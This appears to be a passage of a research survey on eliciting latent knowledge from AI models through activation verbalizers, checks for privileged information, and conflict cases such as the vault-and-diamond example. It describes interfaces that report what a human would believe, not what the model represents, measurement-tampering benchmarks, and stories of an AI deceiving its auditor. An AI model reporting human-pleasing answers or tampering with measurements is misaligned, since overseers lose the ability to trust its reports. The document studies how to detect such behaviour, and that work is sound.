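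Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained new autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. For the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6 percent of the claims. If the rate was at all similar for Denamganaï's conversations, many of the claims that the rivals changed were already false, so neither version was true. This could explain part of the poor result, but it would also be a reason to doubt the descriptions.

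Lek and colleagues also identify a blind spot in the loss. If z and the reconstruction u both have length 1, then

E‖z − u‖² = 2 − 2u · μ,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. The best possible loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖, so a description can earn a reward only by changing this average. Suppose that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. Without a description μ is zero and the loss is 2. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south cancel out, so μ is still zero and the loss is still 2.

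Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, az + bε, where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor uses the description to estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "north or south" now helps, because it rules out east. The verbalizer's reward is

−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ,

with ε̂ the estimated noise and λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost pure signal. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

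| Model described | Released autoencoder | Retrained with the usual loss | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information. When a judge used only the descriptions to classify the source texts, its accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two retrained versions. Still, most claims in the descriptions remain unsupported, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't depend on whether they are supported.

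A claim marked as unsupported isn't necessarily an error, because the judge has only the source text. In the vault example, a judge with access only to the footage would mark "someone has tampered with the camera" as unsupported. A rising rate of unsupported claims could therefore include true reports of what the predictor represents. Invented names and quotations are clearly not such reports, but the score counts both as unsupported.

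*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses hallucination by separating reconstruction from question answering. An adapter and a decoder reconstruct a text from the hidden state without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. If the text is a good copy of the input, this is the same procedure a human simulator follows.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

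Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its activations from reading the text. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions.

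The activations therefore seem to hold information that Qwen fails to use in its answers. The descriptions might also present stylistic clues in a more convenient form, or contain inferences by the verbalizer, so the result doesn't show where the knowledge came from. The larger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so at least some of the facts could be inferred from the text.

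In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. A similar method might suit the vault, where the owner wants a description of the difference between two states with identical footage.

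Bazzani and Mossing also changed the training by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions and, for the last 50 steps, having a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions turned vague when the researchers used this reward throughout training. The reward also requires a judge who knows the truth, because one who trusted the vault's screen would penalise "the diamond is gone" even if it were true.

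All the measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems. Neither longer training nor the new inputs helped the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

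### Using the method on a video model

In an autoencoder for V-JEPA 2, neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor could be a copy of the predictor, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't read or write text. The verbalizer would need an adapter to read the predictor's vectors. The reconstructor would be a language model with a new output layer, trained to predict V-JEPA 2's features from words. The builder would also have to choose which features to reconstruct, since a single frame has 256 vectors and a short description can't capture them all.

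*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) comes closest to showing that the first step can work. It uses adapters to pass other language models' states to an unchanged autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.820 to 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own states. But these models all learned from text, so their states probably resemble Qwen's much more than a video model's would.

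The supervised start would be harder to replace. Claude could guess which features of a text a language model uses to predict the next word, but it's much less clear what V-JEPA 2 uses to predict the hidden parts of a video. Captions would be the obvious substitute, though they leave out much of what a video shows. They would also be the main link between the verbalizer's words and the predictor's states. If no starting example connects the word "tampered" with a state that represents tampering, the verbalizer could distinguish such states but use some other word for them. A builder could add simulated thefts with correct labels to the starting examples, then check whether the verbalizer's use of the word still matches the state when the footage looks normal.

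## Checking whether an answer came from the model

A verbalizer might use the word "tampered" correctly in every test but base it on the footage, the wording of the question or the language model's training data about burglaries, rather than on the perceptual model. To find out where the answers come from, a builder can remove one possible source at a time and see whether accuracy falls.

The aim is to show that the answers contain privileged information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) borrows this term from philosophy for information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not from its input alone. The latent state can't hold more about the scene than the input does, but it can reflect facts the predictor learned in training and conclusions an observer couldn't reach in practice. In the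 vault example, the tampering follows from the list of actions, but no guard could work it out.

### Five checks

The easiest check is to ask the questions with no activations, or with the average activation in their place. Any remaining accuracy comes from the language model's prior knowledge, the wording of the questions and patterns the interface learned from its training text. Accuracy should fall to about the level of always giving the most common answer, which can be high. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a model that received no information about a patient still got the patient's sex right 70 percent of the time. The study's final verbalizer also scored 70 percent, so its score is not evidence that it got the patient's sex from the activation.

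An interface may also fail without activations because it was never trained without them. The builder should therefore also supply activations from a different input, as Yamamoto and colleagues did with their verbalizer for image generators. These activations have the usual form but are unrelated to the correct answer, so the check rules out sentences that would suit almost any input. Accuracy should again be close to guessing, and the answers should fit the other input. If the question is about a clip of a blue car and the activations come from a clip of a red one, the interface should answer "red".

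The next step is to test whether a language model can give the same answers from the raw input, without the predictor. If this baseline does as well as the interface, the interface may only be describing the input. The baseline should do clearly worse on facts that the predictor is supposed to contribute. The comparison is fair only if the baseline has had the same training on the questions and can perceive the input well, which for video requires a good image encoder of its own.

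The builder can then repeat the test with a predictor that lacks the fact, fitting the interface to it as before. To test colour, the builder could use a predictor trained on black-and-white video, and to test motion, one trained on single frames. If the answers stay accurate, the interface must be supplying the fact itself or computing it from other features. If the original predictor was the source, accuracy on that fact should fall to about chance, while accuracy on other facts stays the same. An untrained network, like the one Merullo and colleagues connected to GPT-J, is easier to obtain but lacks all the facts at once.

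The last check changes the latent state directly. Suppose that v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that a probe associates with the fact. Then

z′ = z − (v · z)v

removes the part of the state that lies along v, and adding a multiple of v strengthens it. Answers about the fact should get worse or flip, while answers about other facts should stay the same, and removing a random direction should have little effect. This rules out answers that rest on something else in the state that merely tends to accompany the fact. A partial drop is harder to interpret, because the state may encode the fact in other directions too, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment on speed. *Evidence-RL* (2026) applies a related test to pictures. It replaces the visual evidence for an answer to find out whether the answer depends on that evidence or on irrelevant context and prior knowledge.

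### A worked example

Suppose a builder runs these checks on a video predictor connected to a language model, using kitchen clips and questions with four options. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | What is in the kettle? | What colour is the pan? | Which cup will fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| No activations | 89% | 31% | 25% |
| Another clip's activations | 89% | 28% | 24% |
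| Language model with the raw clip | 91% | 93% | 43% |
| Predictor that lacks the fact | 90% | 33% | 29% |
| Fact's direction removed | 90% | 41% | 34% |

The kettle answers come from the language model, which outputs "water" whatever it receives. The answers about the pan depend on colour information in the latent state, but an onlooker answers even more accurately, so they could be descriptions of the clip. The answers about the cups are the best evidence of privileged information, because their accuracy falls sharply when the predictor lacks the fact, and an onlooker with the same clip is right much less often. Reporting only the average of the first row, 85 percent, would hide these differences.

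### What the input alone can answer

Li and colleagues ran the raw-input check on two methods for putting a language model's activations into words. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token in the text. Patchscopes uses an untrained verbalizer and the activation of a single token. The target model and the verbalizer were copies of the same language model. The questions covered six subjects, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. For comparison, the same model also answered the questions from the text alone. The table gives average accuracy.

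| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require privileged information, so researchers who had used it as evidence that verbalizers work hadn't shown that verbalizers reveal anything about the target. But the tie doesn't rule out that LIT uses the target's knowledge. The target and the verbalizer are copies, so a perfect report of that knowledge would also score about as well as the model does by itself.

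The same team then showed that a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained another copy of the model to reconstruct the text and scored the results with BLEU, which compares short word sequences and gives 100 for an exact match. From the activations of all tokens, the reconstructions scored about 95. From a single activation, the Llama copy scored about 6, and a different model, T5-Base, scored 13. These reconstructions often kept the form of a sentence but changed its details. T5-Base, for example, turned "Pizza Hut Park" into "the Emirates Stadium". When an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the full reconstructions, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. The experiment shows that reconstructing the text and then answering from it, as a human simulator would, is enough to explain LIT's score, though LIT may work differently.

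### Facts that only one model knows

Telling the explanations apart requires that the target has learned something the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, which the verbalizer never received. The target then processed the words "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to answer questions about that person's country, favourite food and other details.

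The facts came in three versions. In the first, they suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled them, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, both names and facts were invented, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who played Zephyrball. The table gives the accuracy for countries with Llama.

| Facts the target learned | Facts that count as correct | Text only | LIT |
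|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Plausible | – | 0.94 |
| Invented | Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the shuffled version, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the verbalizer nearly always (0.94) named the country that suited the name. It evidently recovered the name from the activations and supplied the country from its own knowledge. Without the shuffled version, the 0.72 in the first row would have looked like a successful report of what the target had learned.

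Both methods also scored zero on all six subjects for the invented people, although the target could complete 50 to 92 percent of those facts, depending on the subject. These zeros are less conclusive because the activations may not have contained the answers. A language model may look up a person's country only when the text calls for it, so the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" might not contain the country, Veloria. On a larger set of 200 invented people with at most ten possible answers per subject, a linear probe found the right answer for only 18 to 38 percent of new people. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10 percent of the time, so the activations probably contained little of this information.

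Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by training a verbalizer on the invented people and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned about them. A faithful report would have scored zero, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45. None of the correct answers can have come from Llama's knowledge of these people, though some may be guesses, since the verbalizer had learned which answers were possible. LIT therefore fails the check that uses a model lacking the fact.

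These comparisons depend on how answers are scored. Patchscopes generates one output for each layer of the verbalizer and is marked right if any of them contains the correct word. It scored 0.27 on the shuffled board games, but a language model given the same number of attempts and no activations scored 0.19, so much of the 0.27 may not reflect access to the target's knowledge. A baseline can also be too low. On the plausible facts, Ministral's text-only version named the right country only 3 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for LIT, mostly because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit with conversational filler.

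Rewording the questions is another test, because an answer that reports the target's state shouldn't depend on the phrasing. In the worst case, a harmless rewording cut accuracy on one subject by 60 percent. When a question included the claim that the official currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer matched the claim, although the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin.

### Which results apply to images and video

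The raw-input check is just as important for a video model, because an onlooker can describe most of what happens in a clip. But the close match between LIT and the text-only baseline depends on the target and the verbalizer being copies of the same model. No copy of V-JEPA 2 can produce text, and its language interface starts with different knowledge, so a faithful report of its latent state could do better or worse than an onlooker. Patchscopes without training also depends on the two models matching, because a language model that hasn't been trained on a video model's vectors can't be expected to interpret them correctly.

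Text is easier to recover almost verbatim than video because it consists of a limited set of tokens. V-JEPA 2's training doesn't reward it for keeping every pixel, so an interface probably couldn't recover the footage exactly. But a human simulator would only need to recover enough of the footage to answer the question.

Li and colleagues also had Ministral verbalize Llama's activations. LIT's average accuracy over the six subjects fell from 0.64 to 0.08, and in one case it gave Japan as the home of paella. This drop may be a concern for perceptual models, since their vectors are always foreign to a language model. However, Li and colleagues allow that their training may have been inadequate, and other results suggest that training can solve the problem. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a small Qwen model with an adapter scored 0.62 on questions about texts that Llama had processed,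 slightly better than the 0.61 of a verbalizer built on Llama itself. Assran and colleagues' system for V-JEPA 2 also answers questions well, even though its two models are unrelated.

The test with mismatched knowledge seems the most useful to adapt. A builder could train a video predictor on simulated clips in which red balls float and blue balls fall, while keeping this rule out of any text the language model receives. They would then show the predictor a hand about to release a red ball and ask the interface what will happen next. If the interface answers "it will fall", it is relying on the language model's knowledge of ordinary physics. If it answers "it will float", the answer probably came from the predictor.

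### Fewer invented details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, published in September 2026, presents a method for reducing the guessing. The system reconstructs a text from the activation and answers questions from that text. To improve the reconstructions, it generates eight versions of each text, and preference training favours those that lead to correct answers and match the original's names and numbers. This training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers questions directly.

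The clearest improvement is that the new system invents fewer names. In tests on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, verbalizers that answer directly invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, while the new system did so in 10 percent. It gave the right name in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 9 percent for the others, so it mostly omits names it can't recover, which is much less harmful than inventing them. However, the training also made more than a third of the Qwen model's outputs highly repetitive.

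All the rewards compare the reconstruction with the original text. The method can therefore make a verbalizer describe the input more accurately, but it doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting a conclusion that the target model reached but that isn't in the text.

### The usual number of legs

Similar assumptions affect language models' answers about pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading systems of the time on pictures with one unusual detail, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The systems identified and counted everything correctly in ordinary pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers would have been right for the ordinary versions. When animals had an extra leg, the systems counted correctly in about 1 percent of the bird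 pictures and 2.5 percent of the mammal pictures. Removing the background raised overall accuracy by 21 points, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points.

The problem persists in newer systems. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. In 77 percent of the errors, the system gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on the altered ones. Systems were more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

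Those tests ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four of the systems raised their accuracy on altered pictures by about 4 points. Warning all the systems that some pictures were unrealistic raised accuracy by about the same amount. How often a system gives the expected but wrong answer also depends on the subject of the picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), the older GPT-5 did so for 84.5 percent of altered counting pictures and 14.5 percent of altered industrial ones.

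These errors reveal a gap in the first two checks. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the results hardly changed, so the systems must recognise the parrot in the picture and then recall how many legs parrots usually have. Removing the picture, or replacing it with one of a spider, would therefore change the answer, and a builder might wrongly conclude that the system counts the legs in the picture. To rule out recall, the builder needs pictures in which the animal stays the same and the number of legs changes.

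### Where the count gets lost

If a system says that a five-legged dog has four legs, either the encoder missed the extra leg or the language model failed to use that information. A probe on the frozen encoder can help show which. The builder trains the probe to count legs in both ordinary and altered pictures, so that the species alone doesn't predict the number, and then applies it to new pictures that the system got wrong. If the probe finds five legs, the encoder represented them and the information was lost later. If the probe also fails, the encoder may not represent the extra leg, or the probe may be too weak to find it.

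*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used probes of this kind to recover the true number of objects from image encoders in systems that sometimes gave the wrong number. The paper also warns against probes trained to predict whether the system will make a mistake, because they can succeed by detecting crowded scenes, where mistakes are more common.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used altered pictures from Vo and colleagues to trace the count through the language model. It examined cases in which two Qwen systems gave the usual number instead of the true one. A probe on a middle layer gave the true number a probability above one half in 50 percent of these cases for the smaller system and 62 percent for the larger, but later layers favoured the usual number. In those cases at least, the language model gave the wrong answer even though the right count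 was available to it.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which covers the colours, materials and shapes of objects, gives the most careful estimate of how often this happens. It uses a probe to check whether the image vectors inside the language model favour the right word, such as "red", over its rivals. The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70 percent of Qwen's.

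A probe can find evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculate a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence was present. The probe should find nothing in most of the remaining share, 1 − μ. To estimate how often, they make the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object, and assume that the probe would find nothing at least as often if the evidence were truly absent. It follows that

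μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after blurring).

If the probe finds nothing in 15 percent of the errors, and in 60 percent after blurring, then μ is at least 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75 percent. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61 percent for Qwen. Directing more attention to the object also corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

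These figures show that language models often fail to use visual information they have, as Fu and colleagues found with other tasks. The figures don't show that the encoder had already computed the answer, because the probe reads vectors inside the language model, which may have done part of the computation. Finding out what a perceptual model represents would still require probing the encoder itself.

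### What a human simulator would pass

None of the five checks reliably detects a human simulator, because the simulator also needs the activations to recover the observation. If the activations are missing or come from another clip, it recovers no footage or the wrong footage, and its accuracy falls just as a direct translator's would. If the predictor doesn't represent colour, the recovered footage has no colour either. Deleting the direction for the diamond would probably remove the diamond from the recovered footage, so the answer would change as expected.

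A human simulator shouldn't outperform a strong onlooker who receives the raw input. But on ordinary footage a direct translator won't either, because the onlooker is already right. The two interfaces give different answers only in conflict cases, where what a person would say differs from what the predictor represents.

Editing the latent state could, in principle, distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. If a builder adds the direction that represents tampering to the state of a safe vault, a direct translator should report lower confidence that the diamond is there, while a human simulator should give the same answer, provided the edit doesn't change the footage it recovers. But the builder needs correctly labeled examples of tampering behind normal-looking footage to find this direction, and labelers who rely on the footage can't provide them.

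## Testing on cases where a human observer would be wrong

Conflict cases, where a human observer would be wrong, are rare in most collections of footage, so an interface's average accuracy barely reflects its performance on them. Suppose a person watches 1,000 vault clips, judges 950 correctly and is fooled by a faked picture in the other 50. One interface is a direct translator that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of clip. Another is a human simulator that always gives the person's answer. Both are right on about 95 percent of all the clips, but the simulator is wrong on all 50 that fooled the person.

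| Interface | 950 ordinary clips | 50 conflict cases | All 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Human simulator | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |

The averages are identical, although the human simulator misses every faked picture. If q is the share of conflict cases and a is the translator's accuracy, the simulator scores 1 − q overall and beats the translator whenever q is less than 1 − a. With ten conflict cases in 1,000 clips, the simulator would score 99 percent and the translator 95, so a builder who chose the interface with the higher average would choose the simulator.

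The score on conflict cases can also mislead if a builder reports it alone. Every conflict case in this example shows a diamond that isn't there, so an interface that always answered "stolen" would get all 50 right. The builder needs genuine clips that look just like the faked ones, and has to report the accuracy on both. An interface that guessed would score about 50 percent on each. A score of 50 percent on the conflict cases could also come from an interface that translates for some kinds of tampering and simulates for others, so the builder should break the results down by kind of tampering.

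A score of zero is evidence of human simulation only if the predictor represents the theft, because otherwise a direct translator would be wrong too. Researchers can check whether it does by training a probe on the true answers.

### Building the set

For each clip, the builder needs answers from people who saw only what the observers are supposed to see, and the true answer from another source.

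| Source of the true answer | Example in the vault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged tampering | A trusted person removes the diamond and plays the camera a recording | Covers only tricks that the person can think of |
| A second instrument | A scale under the pedestal records the weight | One trick may fool both instruments |
| A simulator | The program stores the diamond's position | The interface may answer differently for real footage |
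| Later confirmation | An inspection the next day finds a fake | Some tampering never comes to light |

If the builder uses the scale only for labels, the predictor needs another way to detect the theft, such as its list of actions. Otherwise, the clip misleads both the predictor and the person, so it isn't a conflict case.

Later confirmation is unavailable in the cases where it matters most. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen rips after the robber has left, and whoever sees the rip can go back and label the earlier footage correctly. But the Alignment Research Center also asks researchers to consider tampering that no later action would reveal, such as disconnecting the camera and actuators from the real vault and connecting them to a convincing simulation.

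The test is safer if the builder uses only clips that still fool skilled people who can replay the footage. If the clips only fooled people who watched them once and in a hurry, an interface that simulates a careful observer will get many of them right and be mistaken for a direct translator.

A series of clips that changes gradually can show more than unrelated clips. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a summary of proposals from a 2022 contest, describes a robber who puts up the screen faster at each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can notice. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and says the diamond is safe in the tenth.

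The proposal was to penalise the interface during training when its answer jumps between two similar situations. The Alignment Research Center objects that the predictor's own state may jump between them, in which case an honest interface's answer would jump too. This is less of a problem in a test, where the builder can check whether the answer flips at the speed at which people stop noticing the screen.

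### A benchmark with a stolen diamond

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all be wrong at once. The datasets consist of text, so the predictors are language models, but one dataset recreates the vault in short Python programs. In each program, a list called the vault contains a diamond object. Code for a protector and a robber changes the list or the program around it. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has rigged the shine and printed-contents measurements.

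The measurements stand in for the camera footage. A person who had only the measurements would conclude that the diamond is safe whenever all three are positive, and a human simulator would give the same answer.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, but the data don't mark these cases. The team first trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to recover the truth from it without using true labels for the untrusted programs. The score is an AUROC, here the chance that a program with a real diamond ranks above one with faked measurements. All the programs in this comparison have positive measurements, so a perfect human simulator couldn't rank them and would score 0.5.

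One method trains a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagree. If the hardness is right for a diamond but the shine is wrong, someone may have tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The probe is then used to detect similar signs in programs where all the measurements agree, and it scored 0.93. Another method, which scored 0.91, trains a probe to separate trusted programs with positive measurements from untrusted ones, in the hope that the faked cases are the most unusual.

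These scores are encouraging, but they overstate how much the probes reveal about the diamond. The test left out programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it, so a probe that detected only tampering could do as well as one that tracked the diamond. Detecting tampering would be enough to raise an alarm, but a direct translator should also be able to report that the diamond is safe when a camera has been rigged. The results hardly changed when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in these particular programs.

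The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditor instead. The probe for disagreement did best there but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. It also beat the simple baselines on a dataset about rewriting texts. In the last dataset, the task was to tell whether a program that passes all its tests is correct, and no method improved clearly on the simplest baselines.

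*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* suggests that results may be weaker on the last two datasets because failed tampering attempts leave no strong evidence in them. In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the same team argues that such evidence makes tampering easier to detect than other information a model has and people don't. The vault is therefore a favourable case. The benchmark seems to have no direct successor, and a version for video models would be valuable.

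### Facts that doctors can't see

Medical images provide conflict cases without any tampering, because some models can detect facts in them that doctors can't. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients, as described in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. In the larger group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, while always guessing the average age would have been off by 7.1 years. Poplin and colleagues report that nobody had previously thought such facts were present or measurable in these photographs. But they didn't ask eye doctors to guess, so they have no direct comparison with people.

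The true answers came from patients' records, which are a much better source than a viewer's opinion. But the networks were trained on those answers, so they already output the patient's sex and don't need a language interface to report it. A predictor that learned such a fact without labels for it would be a better test case.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports. They froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its features to predict patients' sex, age group and recorded race. Three radiologists judged the same 480 X-rays.

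| Fact | Classifier on CheXzero's features (AUROC) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: female | 0.92 | Fairly accurate |
| Age: 18–40 | 0.94 | Much less accurate |
| Race: Black | 0.78 | Barely better than guessing |

Questions about age and race are more useful than questions about sex, which would be a poor test because a direct translator and a human simulator would both usually be right. An interface that gave the answers these radiologists would give could hardly do better than chance on race, while the features support an AUROC of 0.78.

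Yang and colleagues used a classifier to read the information from CheXzero's features, so their results show that it is there, but not whether anyone can get it by asking in words. CheXzero also accepts text, so a builder could test this by comparing each X-ray with phrases such as "a Black patient" and "a White patient". If the phrases scored near 0.5, the model might have learned to associate X-rays only with what radiologists notice, or the reports might mention race too rarely for the words to become linked to the features.

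Regardless of what the features contain, a language model giving a written answer might repeat the claim from medical texts that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. A score that counted this as a sensible refusal would reward the model for simulating a human.

It is also unclear what these models represent when they predict race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) studied this ability, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* notes that others had predicted race accurately from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. In the latter paper's own study of heart ultrasound videos, predictions of age and sex carried over from one institution to another, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics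 that differed between the groups. If so, an accurate report of the latent state would name those characteristics, and an interface that named the patient's race would be adding its own inference.

Medical cases also separate the two interfaces less sharply than the vault does. Radiologists mostly don't know the patient's race, so a simulated radiologist would be right about half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question by guessing. A simulated guard would always be wrong about a faked picture, because the guard is confident in the wrong answer. Medical tests need more cases for the same certainty, though hospital records can supply them.

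### Why an adapter makes human simulation cheap

Conflict cases would matter less if training naturally favoured direct translation. Christiano and colleagues consider whether a penalty on complexity might have this effect, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state. They object that the predictor could be so large, and could represent the world so differently from people, that the translator would be more complicated than the simulator.

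Connecting the predictor to a language model weakens the case for translation further. If an interface starts from nothing, the two options cost roughly

simulator: C(observation) + C(human answers)
translator: C(facts),

where each C is the amount that training has to add. C(observation) is the cost of recovering what the camera shows, C(human answers) the cost of modelling what people would say about it, and C(facts) the cost of finding the facts in the latent state. A pretrained language model has already learned from text what people say about diamonds, cameras and pedestals. C(human answers) therefore falls almost to zero, and the simulator only has to recover the observation.

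Keeping the adapter linear doesn't prevent this, because the much larger language model behind it can still work out a person's answer even if the adapter can't. In the same way, Li and colleagues' verbalizer named the countries that suited people's names instead of the ones the target model had learned. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* also considers it very likely that, in models pretrained on human text, what people think is more prominent than what is true.

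A good reply to this argument is that if one direction in the latent state separates a safe diamond from a stolen one, the adapter only has to connect that direction to "yes" and "no", which may be easier than recovering the footage. But to answer this question, a human simulator only has to detect whether a diamond is visible, and the latent state may well have a direction for that too.

A small calculation shows what would decide between the two directions. Suppose that the latent state consists of two numbers, αv and βd. Here v is 1 if a diamond is visible and −1 if not, d is 1 if the diamond is really there and −1 if not, and α and β describe how strongly the predictor represents each fact. In the training clips, v and d are always equal. A linear classifier that starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent ends up with weights proportional to α and β, because every training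 clip pushes the weights along the same line. Its score is then proportional to

α²v + β²d.

For a faked picture, v = 1 and d = −1, so the score is proportional to α² − β². With α = 1 and β = 2, this is −3, and the classifier correctly outputs "no". With α = 2 and β = 1, it is 3, and the classifier wrongly outputs "yes". The training labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the predictor represents the picture or the diamond more strongly. A predictor trained to forecast footage is likely to represent the picture strongly.

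On Roger and colleagues' stories, a linear probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the truth was easy to read from the model's features. But when the team trained probes only on trusted stories, where the measurements are always right, some scored well below 0.5. They ranked stories with faked profits above stories with real ones, which is worse than a perfect human simulator would do. The dataset had only about 400 trusted stories, all in a simplified style, and the model had first learned to predict the measurements, so other systems may do better, but a builder can't assume that they will.

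### A reporter that uses the state as a random seed

True labels for conflict cases are scarce, so several entrants in the contest proposed a reward that doesn't need them. They would reward interfaces whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state, because a direct translator can give different answers about two vaults with identical footage, while an ordinary human simulator can't.

The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which an interface recovers the footage, works out which situations a person would consider possible, and picks one using the latent state as a random seed. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random-looking choices, so the same seed always produces the same choices. The interface then describes the situation it picked as if it were true.

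Suppose 2,000 clips show a perfect picture of the diamond and 100 of them are fake. A guard who knows this can't tell which ones, and so gives each clip a 5 percent chance of being fake.

| Interface | "Stolen" for 1,900 genuine clips | "Stolen" for 100 faked clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect direct translator | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Human simulator giving the likeliest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
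| Random-seed reporter (expected) | 95 | 5 | 100 |

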